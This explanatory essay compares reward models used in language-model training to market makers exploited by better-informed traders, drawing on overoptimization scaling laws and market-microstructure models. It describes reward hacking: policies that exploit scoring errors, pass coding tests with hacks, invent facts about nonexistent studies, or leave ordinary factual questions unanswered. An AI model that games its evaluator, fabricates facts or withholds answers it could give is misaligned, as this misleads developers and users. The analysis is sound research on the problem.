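# Reward models as market makers exploited by better-informed policies

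## What is a reward model, and how does training come to exploit it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to measure how good the response is. AI developers use reward models late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some of the scores are wrong, and the algorithm favors a response with a mistakenly high score as much as one that deserves the same score. Market makers in financial markets have a similar problem. They post prices at which anyone may buy or sell, and people who know more than they do trade where those prices are wrong. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how closely the two problems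 match.

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The base policy is the same model before this stage of training. The evaluator is whatever scores the responses.

### From comparisons to scores

Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so most reward models start from comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released about 65,000 of these choices.

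The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. To fit a reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If a labeler preferred A but the model scores A half a point below B, the formula gives the labeler's choice a probability of 38%, and fitting pushes A's score up and B's down.

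The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any predicted choice. The data therefore cannot determine a zero point, and developers choose one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of their human-written summaries to zero.

The labels are noisy too. Labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, ranked between four and nine responses at a time and agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Random disagreement mostly averages out with enough data, but raters' habits do not. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased toward length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version less than two-thirds of the time, while other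 people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. Raters may also favor answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn to reward agreement, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes.

A reward model is one of several kinds of evaluator. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the final answer or run tests on the code, and the reward is 1 or 0. This removes the labelers' noise, but tests usually check only necessary conditions, so a pass shows only that none of the checked faults turned up (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). Where no program can check the work, developers often use another language model as a judge, frequently with a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. Some developers combine the two. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer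 environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its reward weights a judge model's five-part rubric score against a rule-based program at nine to one, and the program is there to make the judge harder to exploit. All of these evaluators map an output to a number and are sometimes wrong, so they can be treated alike here.

### Two ways to push on the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces a response, the evaluator scores it, and the algorithm makes that response somewhat more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Over many rounds the policy drifts from the base policy. This drift is usually measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, in units called nats. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged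 over the outputs that the trained policy produces. A policy that always gives an answer the base policy gave one time in ten has moved log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Developers commonly penalize the policy for this drift. The algorithm then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty per nat. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem, along with the rest of the standard theory. The best policy multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, each extra point of score makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and with β at 0.5, 7.4 times as likely. The score in the exponent is the evaluator's, mistakes included, so a point awarded in error raises an output's relative probability by the same factor as a deserved one.

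Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The base policy produces n responses to the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the top one. This selection creates a new policy, which moves further from the base policy as n increases. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base is by convention given as log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this is only an upper bound. It is close to the actual divergence when the base policy rarely produces the same output twice in n tries, but can be far off otherwise.

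### Ten outputs

In an invented example, a base policy can produce any of ten outputs for a prompt, each with probability one in ten. The proxy reward is the score the evaluator gives an output, and the gold reward is the score the output deserves. The error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, so it is positive when the evaluator overrates the output.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
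|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gold reward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Error | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +6 |

This is a decent evaluator by ordinary standards. Its errors average zero over the base policy, and it correctly orders 35 of the 40 pairs whose gold rewards differ. Its one bad mistake is giving the highest score to J, a mediocre output.

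Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n selects each response when no two scores tie. J wins unless it is missing from all n draws, so its probability of winning is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The probabilities for the other nine can be calculated the same way.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Exploitation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
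| 2 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.73 |

Exploitation here means the average error on the trained (or selected) policy's outputs minus the average error on the base policy's outputs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word in a related sense, for credit that the training judge gives but a panel of stronger judges does not. In the table, exploitation grows from the first step, but nothing looks wrong at first because gold reward is still rising. Between n = 4 and n = 8, gold reward starts to fall while proxy reward keeps rising, a stage called overoptimization. By n = 16, the selected outputs are worse on average than the base policy's. Reward hacking is a broader term for any way of raising the proxy reward that fails to serve, or harms, the intended goal.

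Weakening a KL penalty has the same effect. In this example, the average gold reward falls from 6.4 at β = 3 to 5.7 at β = 1 and 4.7 at β = 0.5, where J has 86% of the probability. The example also shows that the conventional formula for best-of-n KL divergence can overstate it. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, but no policy over these ten outputs can diverge from the starting policy by more than 2.3.

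### The overoptimization curves

The rise and fall appears in real systems. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizing policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Mapping the whole curve this way would have taken a great many human judgments.

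In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labeling by using a large reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work, as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and measured the gold score throughout. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They set the KL penalty to zero except when testing its effect.

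Their curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of distance from the base policy. With the base policy's average gold reward set to zero, the gold reward R fits

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast optimization raises the gold reward at first, and β measures how fast further optimization erodes that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers say it probably fails near that point. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

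Results improved smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit all proxy sizes while β shrank with larger proxies, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparison data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Proxy reward kept rising roughly in line with d, and the researchers found no formula that fit it well.

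Results on single prompts are messier than the averages. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to one that named a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to optimization carrying the policy to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding. J in the table is an example of this kind of error, a large one at the top of the scale. Gao and colleagues also show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve, expected gold reward would always increase with proxy reward, only more slowly. With equal variances,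 each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward.

A larger policy did not seem to exploit the same reward model faster, though the researchers had expected it to. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same proxy with 12 million parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A repeat with a proxy of 3 billion parameters gave similar results. This is real evidence against the researchers' expectation, but it is limited because they tested only two policy sizes. They also judged that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

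The InstructGPT developers had added a KL penalty to limit overoptimization. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy reached at a given divergence but had no measurable effect on the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, so its effect on gold reward resembled stopping the training early. They cautioned that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

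The gold standard was itself a reward model, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so the experiment could not measure how the gold model's scores differ from what people want, however much data it used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train no separate reward model, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended them to cover the amount of preference data.

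The proxy stayed frozen throughout each of these optimization runs. Every output the policy might produce had a score, and that score did not change however often the output recurred or whatever the results were. Few dealers would agree to trade at prices they could not revise, but the evaluator can be treated as a dealer that does.

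## How does a market maker lose to better-informed traders?

A market maker, or dealer, posts a bid, the price at which it buys, and an ask, the price at which it sells. The difference between them is the spread. Part of the spread pays for staff, equipment and the risk of holding an inventory. Even a dealer with none of these costs, whose prices were right on average, would need a spread, because some traders know more than the dealer and accept a price only when it is wrong in their favor. Economists call the resulting loss adverse selection.

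The idea goes back to "The Only Game in Town", which Jack Treynor, then editor of the *Financial Analysts Journal*, published there in 1971 under the name of Walter Bagehot, a Victorian editor of *The Economist*. Richard Roll's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (American Finance Association, 2017) confirms that Treynor wrote it and summarizes his argument that market makers lose when they trade with informed investors, and charge a spread so that their profits on everyone else make up the loss. Those other traders include people who need cash or have savings to invest, and people who wrongly believe that they know something. Brigida's *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (2022) lists these as separate types, but the dealer gains from both. Both can be called noise traders, because their trades are unrelated to what the asset is really worth.

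Investors easily overlook the same effect when they trade. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, observed that the person on the other side of a trade belongs to the small subset of investors who have a reason to trade just then, though people tend to think of that person as a random member of the investing public. Trading against someone with such a reason can cost far more than the commission. Treynor (1995), in *The Only Game in Town*, the 1971 article republished under his own name, linked the spread to another mistake. Random trades lose the dealer's spread, and weak information may not be enough to earn it back. Some investors assume instead that random trades are as likely to win as to lose, so trades based on any information must do better than break even.

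### A quote as a free option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell it at a fixed price. People normally pay for these options, but *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) pointed out that a dealer who posts an ask and a bid gives informed traders one of each for free.

Suppose a dealer thinks a share is worth $100 and offers to buy at $99 and sell at $101. A trader who learns that the share is really worth $103 buys it for $101, and the dealer loses $2. If the share is worth $97, the trader sells it for $99, and the dealer again loses $2. If it is worth $100.50, the trader does nothing, so the dealer never makes a gain to offset these losses. The dealer therefore loses money to this trader even if the $100 estimate is too low as often as it is too high, and by the same amount. Similarly, the evaluator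 in the table of ten outputs had errors that averaged zero, but best-of-n sampling still found the one output that it badly overrated.

Options are worth more when prices swing widely. If the share turned out to be worth either $90 or $110, the informed trader would make $9 from the same quotes. Copeland and Galai model a dealer who chooses the spread that maximizes expected revenue from uninformed traders minus expected losses to informed ones. They show that this spread grows with the variance of returns and the price of the asset, and shrinks as the market becomes more active.

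### The price that breaks even

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives how large the spread must be if adverse selection is the dealer's only cost. In the model, traders arrive one at a time, and each may buy one unit at the ask, sell one unit at the bid, or leave. The dealer knows what fraction of traders are informed but not which ones.

In a simplified version of their main example, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A fraction v of traders know its value, and they buy if it is 1 and sell if it is 0. The rest are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price.

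Let v be 0.2, so that the next trader comes from a pool of 100, of whom 20 are informed. If the asset is worth 1, the 20 informed traders would all buy, and so would 40 of the 80 noise traders. The chance that the next trader buys is then 60%. If the asset is worth 0, only the 40 noise traders would buy, and the chance is 40%. The two values were equally likely to begin with, so when someone does buy, there is a 60% chance that the asset is worth 1. The dealer therefore breaks even by selling at 0.60. By the same reasoning, the dealer breaks even by buying at 0.40. In general,

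ask = (1 + v)/2

bid = (1 − v)/2

and the spread is simply v.

The dealer's average profits and losses on 100 trades look like this:

| | Dealer quotes 0.50 both ways | Dealer quotes 0.40 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trades with informed traders | −10 | −8 |
| 80 trades with noise traders | 0 | +8 |
| Total | −10 | 0 |

A dealer who buys and sells at 0.50 loses 0.10 per trade on average, even though 0.50 is the best estimate of the asset's value before anyone trades. This happens because a trader's decision to buy or sell is evidence about the value. To break even, the dealer has to set the ask equal to the asset's average value in the cases where someone buys. Even at the right quotes, the dealer loses 0.40 on every informed trade, and noise traders cover that loss by paying 0.10 per trade.

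Competition keeps the quotes from going wider. If a dealer asked 0.65, a rival could ask 0.64 and still make money, and dealers would keep undercutting each other down to 0.60. At 0.59, a dealer would lose 0.01 per sale on average. Glosten and Milgrom describe the break-even quotes as prices the dealer will not regret, because after selling at 0.60, the dealer thinks the asset is worth 0.60.

The dealer needs to know v for this to work. A dealer who thinks that 10% of traders are informed will quote 0.45 and 0.55. If the true figure is 20%, informed traders take 0.09 per trade on average while noise traders pay 0.04, so the dealer loses 0.05 per trade. Glosten and Milgrom avoid this problem by assuming that the dealer knows the statistics of who arrives and when, which real dealers have to estimate.

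Glosten and Milgrom also prove that successive price changes are uncorrelated when adverse selection is the only source of the spread, and that the dealer's costs or profits introduce a negative correlation. Suppose a spread of 0.40 to 0.60 only covered the dealer's costs, and trades carried no information. After a purchase at 0.60, the next trade would be equally likely to happen at 0.40 or 0.60, so its price would average 0.50. Price rises would therefore tend to be followed by falls, and falls by rises. With adverse selection, the purchase raises the dealer's own estimate to 0.60, and the price of the next trade also averages 0.60. In principle, trading records can therefore show how much of a spread comes from adverse selection and how much from the dealer's costs or profits, but the result also depends on how much public news arrives between trades, which is hard to measure.

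### An insider who chooses how much to trade

Informed traders in this market deal in single units, so they have no reason to hold back. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) studies one insider who can trade any quantity and knows that a large order will move the price.

The insider, who knows the asset's value, and the noise traders, who do not, first submit their orders without seeing one another's. The market makers then see the order flow, which is total purchases minus total sales, but not who ordered what. They fill the orders at a single price equal to the asset's expected value given that order flow. Like Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, they break even on average.

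Kyle assumes that the value and the noise traders' net order both follow bell curves. Let p₀ be the expected value before trading, s the standard deviation of the value, and n the standard deviation of the noise traders' order. In equilibrium the price is a straight-line function of order flow:

price = p₀ + λ × (order flow), where λ = s/(2n).

The slope λ is how much the price rises for each extra share traders buy. Kyle calls its inverse the depth of the market, the number of shares it takes to move the price by a dollar.

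Suppose a share has an expected value of $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is $0.005 per share, so an order of 1,000 shares raises the price by $5. If the insider knows the share is worth $110, buying 500 shares raises the expected price to $102.50 and earns an expected $7.50 per share, or $3,750 in total. Buying 1,000 shares raises the expected price to $105 and earns an expected $5,000. Buying 2,000 shares raises the expected price to $110 and leaves no expected profit. The insider therefore earns the most by buying 1,000 shares, which moves the expected price halfway to the true value.

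Meanwhile, the market makers decide how much to move the price in response to orders. If the insider traded more aggressively, order flow would carry more information, and the market makers would make the price more sensitive to it. A more sensitive price gives the insider a reason to trade less. In equilibrium, the insider's orders have the same variance as the noise traders' orders, so half of the variance in order flow is information. The price then reveals half of what the insider knows, meaning that the variance of the value, given the price, is half what it was. In the example, the standard deviation falls from $10 to about $7.

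The insider's profit comes from the noise traders. Their orders push the price against them, up when they are buying on balance and down when they are selling. In the example this costs them $5,000 on average, which equals the insider's average profit. Kyle describes their orders as camouflage. If noise traders trade twice as much, λ halves, the insider trades twice as much and makes twice the profit, and the price reveals exactly as much as before. If they trade hardly at all, almost any order exposes the insider, and the profit shrinks toward zero. The insider's profit also depends on s, the amount there is to know, which matters later for how fast exploitation should grow. Over many rounds of trading, the insider trades gradually, and the price approaches the true value by the end.

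Kyle's market makers see the order before they set the price, which gives them an advantage over a dealer with posted quotes. But in both models, market makers protect themselves by worsening the price for everyone who trades, informed or not.

### When the market shuts

If every trader in the 0-or-1 example knows the value (v = 1), the break-even ask is 1 and the break-even bid is 0. Buyers then pay 1 for an asset worth 1 and sellers get 0 for an asset worth 0, so nobody gains from trading. Glosten and Milgrom cite a general result of this kind, the no-trade theorem that Milgrom and Stokey proved in 1982. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the theorem implies that if traders did not differ in how much they wanted the asset for personal reasons, the dealer would set a spread wide enough to stop all trade.

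As long as some noise traders remain and will trade at any price, the dealer can always avoid losing money on average. As the dealer raises the ask toward 1, the loss on each informed trade shrinks toward zero and the profit on each noise trade grows, so at some price the profits exceed the losses. But real people with savings to invest may refuse to trade at a bad price, and then the market can fail.

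Glosten and Milgrom's own example has a stock worth either $1 or $11. To make it concrete, let the chance of $11 be one in five, so that the expected value is $3. Uninformed traders differ in how much they want the stock, and the most that each would pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. Their break-even equation then gives these results:

| Informed traders | Break-even ask | Uninformed traders willing to buy at that price |
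|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 | 50% |
| 10% | $3.39 | 44% |
| 20% | $4.08 | 32% |
| 30% | none | – |

When 30% of traders are informed, the dealer loses money at any ask below $11. The dealer earns the most from uninformed buyers at an ask of $4.50, about $26 for every 100 traders who arrive, but informed traders take $39 at that price. At $6, informed traders still take $30, and no uninformed buyers remain. In this version of the example, the ask side of the market fails once informed traders make up more than about 23% of the total.

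The dealer can still buy stock, at a bid of about $1.98, because Glosten and Milgrom chose an example in which sellers are less sensitive to price than buyers. With a narrower range of personal valuations, trading can stop on both sides. Glosten and Milgrom compare this failure to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which used-car buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and so offer an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars still on sale falls.

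In this model, a market that has closed on both sides stays closed unless the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way. Trades bring the insiders' information into the price, so when trading stops, the dealer learns nothing and the information gap that caused the closure remains. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that requiring a dealer to break even on every trade may be a bad arrangement. Everyone in their example could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered the money on others, because the losing trades also produce information that later traders can use.

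Competition prevents this, since a rival will undercut any price high enough to subsidize another. Glosten (1989), in *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist*, argued that a dealer without rivals might therefore serve the market better when there is a lot of trading on private information. Competing dealers expect zero profit on every trade, but a monopolist can average profits across trades and so keep the market more liquid, meaning that people can trade more without moving the price so far. This helps explain why an exchange might give one dealer a privileged position in a stock, though the privilege also has drawbacks.

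### Stale quotes

In all these models, the winners know something that the dealer does not. But a dealer can also lose to traders who have only public information, if the posted price is slow to reflect it. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, traders know at once that shares in funds tracking the same index are worth more. Any offer to sell those shares at the old price is now a stale quote. The dealer who posted it tries to cancel while other firms try to buy, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the dealer and four equally fast firms react, the cancellation arrives first only one time in five. Traders call buying or selling against stale quotes "sniping", and economists call it "latency arbitrage".

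Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges. Because exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time, being a millionth of a second faster is worth money, and firms spend heavily on microwave links and on hardware next to the exchange's computers. They estimate that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the matching fund is worth about $75 million a year. Anyone who posts a quote has to charge a wider spread to cover the risk of sniping, which raises trading costs for everyone else. They propose collecting orders and clearing them together at a single price, perhaps every tenth of a second. That would give the dealer time to cancel an outdated quote, and firms trying to buy at the old price would have to compete on price instead of speed.

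Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so nobody could see who had lost a race, which made the whole cost hard to measure. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The UK's financial regulator obtained the records using its legal powers. They cover 43 trading days in 2015 and the 350 largest UK companies, about 2.2 billion messages.

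The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same stock, at the same price and on the same side, almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence cannot explain that number, because messages arriving at random at the same average rate would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other only about four times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's, and won because of small random delays inside the exchange's system.

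Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth about £2, roughly half a tick (the smallest possible price change). About a fifth of races lost money for the winner, judging by prices a second later. The six most successful firms won 82% of races. They did about 80% of the trading against posted quotes but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were traded against.

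Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about 0.005% of what they trade. The effective spread, the standard measure of what it costs to trade immediately, was only about 0.03%, so removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by about 17%. Races also accounted for about 31% of price impact, the movement of prices in the direction of a trade. The rest came from trading outside races, where the older kind of private information would show up.

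They estimate that the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide are about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. This figure is much less certain than the London ones because it assumes that the relationship between race profits and trading volume on one exchange, over nine weeks, holds everywhere else.

In the same records, dealers lost to some traders and earned from others, much as Treynor described in 1971. Aquilina and colleagues calculated the realized spread, which is what whoever posted a quote keeps once the price has had time to move. It was clearly negative for trades in races and modestly positive for other trades, even when one of the fastest firms had posted the quote.

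## How well does a reward model fit the role of a market maker?

In this comparison, the evaluator is a dealer that only buys. Every output has a posted price, which is its score. The policy delivers an output and collects the score, and the developer receives something worth the gold reward. The other terms line up like this:

| Financial market | Training |
|---|---|
| The dealer's bid | Proxy reward |
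| What the asset is worth | Gold reward |
| Bid minus worth | Error |
| Trader who sells to the dealer | Policy |
| Spread | A discount on the score |
| The dealer's trading losses | Bad outputs, at the developer's expense |
| Noise traders | No clear counterpart |

The dealer's break-even rule also applies to reward models, so a score should equal the average gold reward of the outputs that the trained policy produces at that score. Developers usually fit scores to outputs they collected before training the policy, and the average gold reward at the same score may be different for those outputs.

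The closest published comparisons borrow from other parts of economics. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. It calls proxy reward minus gold reward "rent", the economist's word for income gained without producing anything of matching value. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward model as a set of prices and the policy as a producer that supplies more of whatever those prices favor. Both papers are about how prices steer a supplier, not about what the supplier knows. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) sets up a game between policy and evaluator to find the evaluator's mistakes, so that exploitation might help correct them, much as a dealer learns from losing trades. Whether the corrections make the evaluator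 more robust is still an open question.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* uses "market making" in a different sense. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of a procedure, much as a dealer quotes a price. A second model looks for statements that would greatly change what the person thinks. Ricki Heicklen, in *I refuse to join any club that would have me*, argues that adverse selection occurs in many everyday decisions outside financial markets.

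### The policy gains from the price alone

A trader who sells the dealer something worth $4 for $10 makes $6, and a trader who sells something worth $10 at that price makes nothing. A policy whose response is scored 10 receives a reward of 10, whether the response deserved a 4 or a 10. Under a KL penalty, a point awarded in error still counts as much as a deserved one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this property by writing the score as a weighted mix of true quality and a spurious feature.

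This gives the developer some protection that a dealer lacks. Suppose a policy can write either a valid proof or one with a subtle gap, the evaluator gives both a 9, and the base policy writes the valid one three times as often. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the valid proof remains three times as likely. Best-of-n sampling also preserves the ratio if it breaks ties at random. A dealer lacks this protection because a seller who knew which proof was flawed, and could sell the valid one elsewhere for its full value, would sell the dealer only the flawed one. With either training or best-of-n sampling, outputs with a given score on any one prompt are worth as much on average as they were under the base policy. If the evaluator were right on average at every score level for every prompt, neither method would produce exploitation.

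Experiments also suggest that training follows the reward model's score rather than its error. In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama language models against reward models built on the same two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold standard. Neither proxy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion earned about the same proxy reward as answers that did not, although their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. A trader would have taken the chance to sell something worth less at the same price, but the policies' tendency to follow wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of where it started.

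The policies learned whatever raised the score. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% for the Qwen policy and 95% for the Llama policy. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence. After training against it, Qwen policies left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and Llama policies left 98% unanswered. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

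Wang and colleagues tested the link between price and behavior more directly in their forecasting experiments. They retrained copies of a reward model to raise or lower the reward for features such as headers and list markers, then continued training six policies against each copy, in 54 runs. Before each run, they forecast how every feature would change, using only how closely the feature varied with the change in score among responses to the same prompt, and no information about gold reward. The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes where the forecast was consistent across the six policies, and accounted for 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. These figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models, against which responses grew until many hit the length limit.

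A forecast based on the rewards for individual features accounted for only 50%. The evaluator scores whole outputs, so a policy that moves toward one rewarded feature also picks up the features that tend to accompany it. For example, heavily formatted responses also tend to be long, and a forecast based only on the rewards for formatting leaves out length.

The protection in the proof example applies to one prompt at a time and can fail across prompts. For example, suppose two coding problems come up equally often, and an evaluator awards 1 for passing its tests. Out of 100 attempts at each problem, the base policy passes the easy one 50 times honestly and once with a hack, and the hard one once honestly and five times with a hack. Hacks therefore make up 6 of the 57 passes, or 11%. If training then makes nearly every attempt pass but keeps the ratio of honest passes to hacks on each problem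 the same, hacks will be 2% of passes on the easy problem and 83% on the hard one, or 43% of all passes.

This process doesn't require identifying which passes are hacks. The evaluator gives the same score for a pass on either problem, and training increases passes the most where honest ones were rare. If a problem is impossible, every pass is a hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against programs that check answers, makes the general point that expected reward depends only on the share of outputs the program accepts, regardless of how many are correct answers and how many are hacks. It also shows that the accepted share and the hacked share can rise together.

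### Learning the prices by asking

A policy can start with no knowledge of the scores and learn them by trying outputs, whereas Kyle's insider knows the asset's value before trading. In the rent-seeking study, each run had 600 training steps with 512 scored outputs per step, for a total of 307,200 scores. The Qwen proxy was trained on 3,000 comparisons, so it produced about a hundred scores for each comparison. In a market, each of those queries would have been a trade and a chance for the dealer to change the price.

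A policy can learn from scores where the price is high, but not where it is wrong. To aim at the evaluator's mistakes, it would also need some information about gold reward, perhaps from its earlier training. Whether policies have and use such information is an empirical question, and it matters much more for comparing policies with informed traders than for comparing scores with prices.

### Nobody pays the spread

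A reward model has no equivalent of the noise traders whose losses offset what a market maker loses to informed traders. When it underrates an output, the developer gets something better than the score indicates, but cannot use the surplus to make up for an overrated one.

A discount on the reward model's scores can change what the policy learns only if it is larger for some outputs than for others. Subtracting a point from every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty depends only on those differences. In a market, a spread also deters traders whose information is worth less to them than the spread costs. Unless the developer gives the policy a way to decline, it cannot stay out like those traders, because it has to produce an output for every prompt.

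The losses also differ. A dealer who pays $10 for something worth $4 is $6 poorer, but a score costs the developer nothing. The developer instead loses the better output that training could have found. In the earlier table of ten outputs, exploitation reached 4.9 points at n = 16. Best-of-16 averaged a gold reward of 4.9, compared with 8.9 under a perfect evaluator, so the evaluator's mistakes lowered it by 4.0 points. In the rent-seeking study, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward still leveled off instead of collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. The developer and the model's users bear any loss.

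### Overrated and underrated outputs

Traders can sell what a dealer overprices and buy what it underprices, but a policy can only sell its outputs to the reward model. Training makes overrated outputs more common and usually makes underrated ones less common, so the developer misses out on any underrated outputs that were good.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors do harm. They analyzed a simplified policy with one prompt and a fixed list of outputs, updated by exact gradients in very small steps. The policy gives each output a number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the outputs have no features in common, each logit changes at the rate

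probability of the output × (its score − the policy's average score).

An output that scores below the average therefore becomes less probable. How far too low it scores makes little difference, unless it is the best output available, in which case training moves away from the output the developer most wants. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because an output's probability changes at a rate proportional to that probability. The probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially with training time.

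Some of a reward model's errors can help training. Suppose the best output scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.44. The mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.37 and the best output's at 0.014, about 26 times more slowly. The policy can then settle on the mediocre output for a long time. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre output at −1 prevents this delay. By the same logic, giving a bad but common output a middling score can slow training, even if the score is too low to make that output the final winner. A market maker gets no comparable benefit from bidding too little for a mediocre asset.

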